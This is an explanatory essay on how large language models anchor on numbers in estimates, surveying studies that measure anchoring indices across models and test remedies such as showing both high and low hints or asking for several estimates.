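Anchoring is the pull of a number on a later estimate, even when the number is irrelevant. Researchers often measure it with the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (typical estimate after a high number − typical estimate after a low number) ÷ (high number − low number)

Suppose people estimate a river's length at 700 km after seeing the number 1,000, and at 500 km after seeing 600. The anchoring index is the difference between the estimates divided by the difference between the numbers. Here it is 200 ÷ 400, or 0.5, which is typical of people. An index of 0 means the number had no effect, and 1 means the estimate moved as far as the number did.

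Lou and Sun found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o consistently anchored on the hints they were given. Step-by-step reasoning, reflection on the answer and instructions to ignore the hint were not enough to prevent this. Showing the models both the high and the low hint worked better. But most of the hints were relevant to the question. To forecast Tesla's share price, for instance, a model saw last Tuesday's high or low, which a sensible forecaster would also use. Showing both may therefore have helped because it gave the models more balanced evidence.

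Irrelevant numbers have had less effect on stronger models. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, wrote new questions and put a random number before some of them, such as a slot machine result before a question about a pelican's weight. By their criteria, the number affected the answers to 67.5% of these questions for Llama 3.2 1B, 12.8% for GPT-4o and 5.0% for Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model. The criteria count any large enough change in the answer, even one away from the number, so some of these cases may not be anchoring.

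Jhang gave models the same number but attributed it either to a random-number generator or to a reliable reference. (AnchorBench, a 2026 benchmark that Jhang cites, also separates plausible anchors from irrelevant ones.) Random numbers had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, but Qwen3 8B had an anchoring index of about 0.95. A remedy that helps one model can create the same bias in another, since asking for five estimates lowered Qwen's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's from 0.04 to 0.20.

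The model's confidence may explain much of the conflict. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that Llama and Qwen models were harder to anchor when they were more confident, whether or not they were right. Bose's results fit this. An anchor had no effect on gpt-oss-120b when the model could already answer correctly, but when the question was about an invented quantity, its answer was almost the same as the anchor. Bose points out that this may be reasonable, since the anchor was the only information available. Confidence is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the models and the wording of the tests also differed.

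### Similar behaviour and shared causes

There is good reason to expect models to resemble people, because they learn from text that people wrote and developers then train them on people's preferences. Malberg and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 human biases and found each bias in at least some of the models. Some remedies that resemble human ones also work. Rating rival answers made models' confidence more accurate, and withholding information from a model prevents that information from influencing it, as it would with a person. Someone who only needs a prompt that works on one model and one task can test it there without knowing why it works.

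Whether a method carries over to a different model or task depends on why it works. Rating rival answers resembles Hirt and Markman's method of having people explain a second outcome. But Wang and Stengel-Eskin's version can work without the model ever comparing the alternatives, so its success is not evidence that asking for a second explanation in an ordinary chat will help.

A model's average can also match people's when its behaviour differs from theirs. Suppose gpt-oss-120b took an anchoring test in which half the questions were about facts it could recall and half were about invented quantities. Going by Bose's results, its anchoring index would be about 0 on the first half and 0.95 on the second, for an average of 0.48. People average about 0.49 because they are partly anchored even when they know something about the answer. The model would match them almost exactly without being partly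 anchored on either kind of question.
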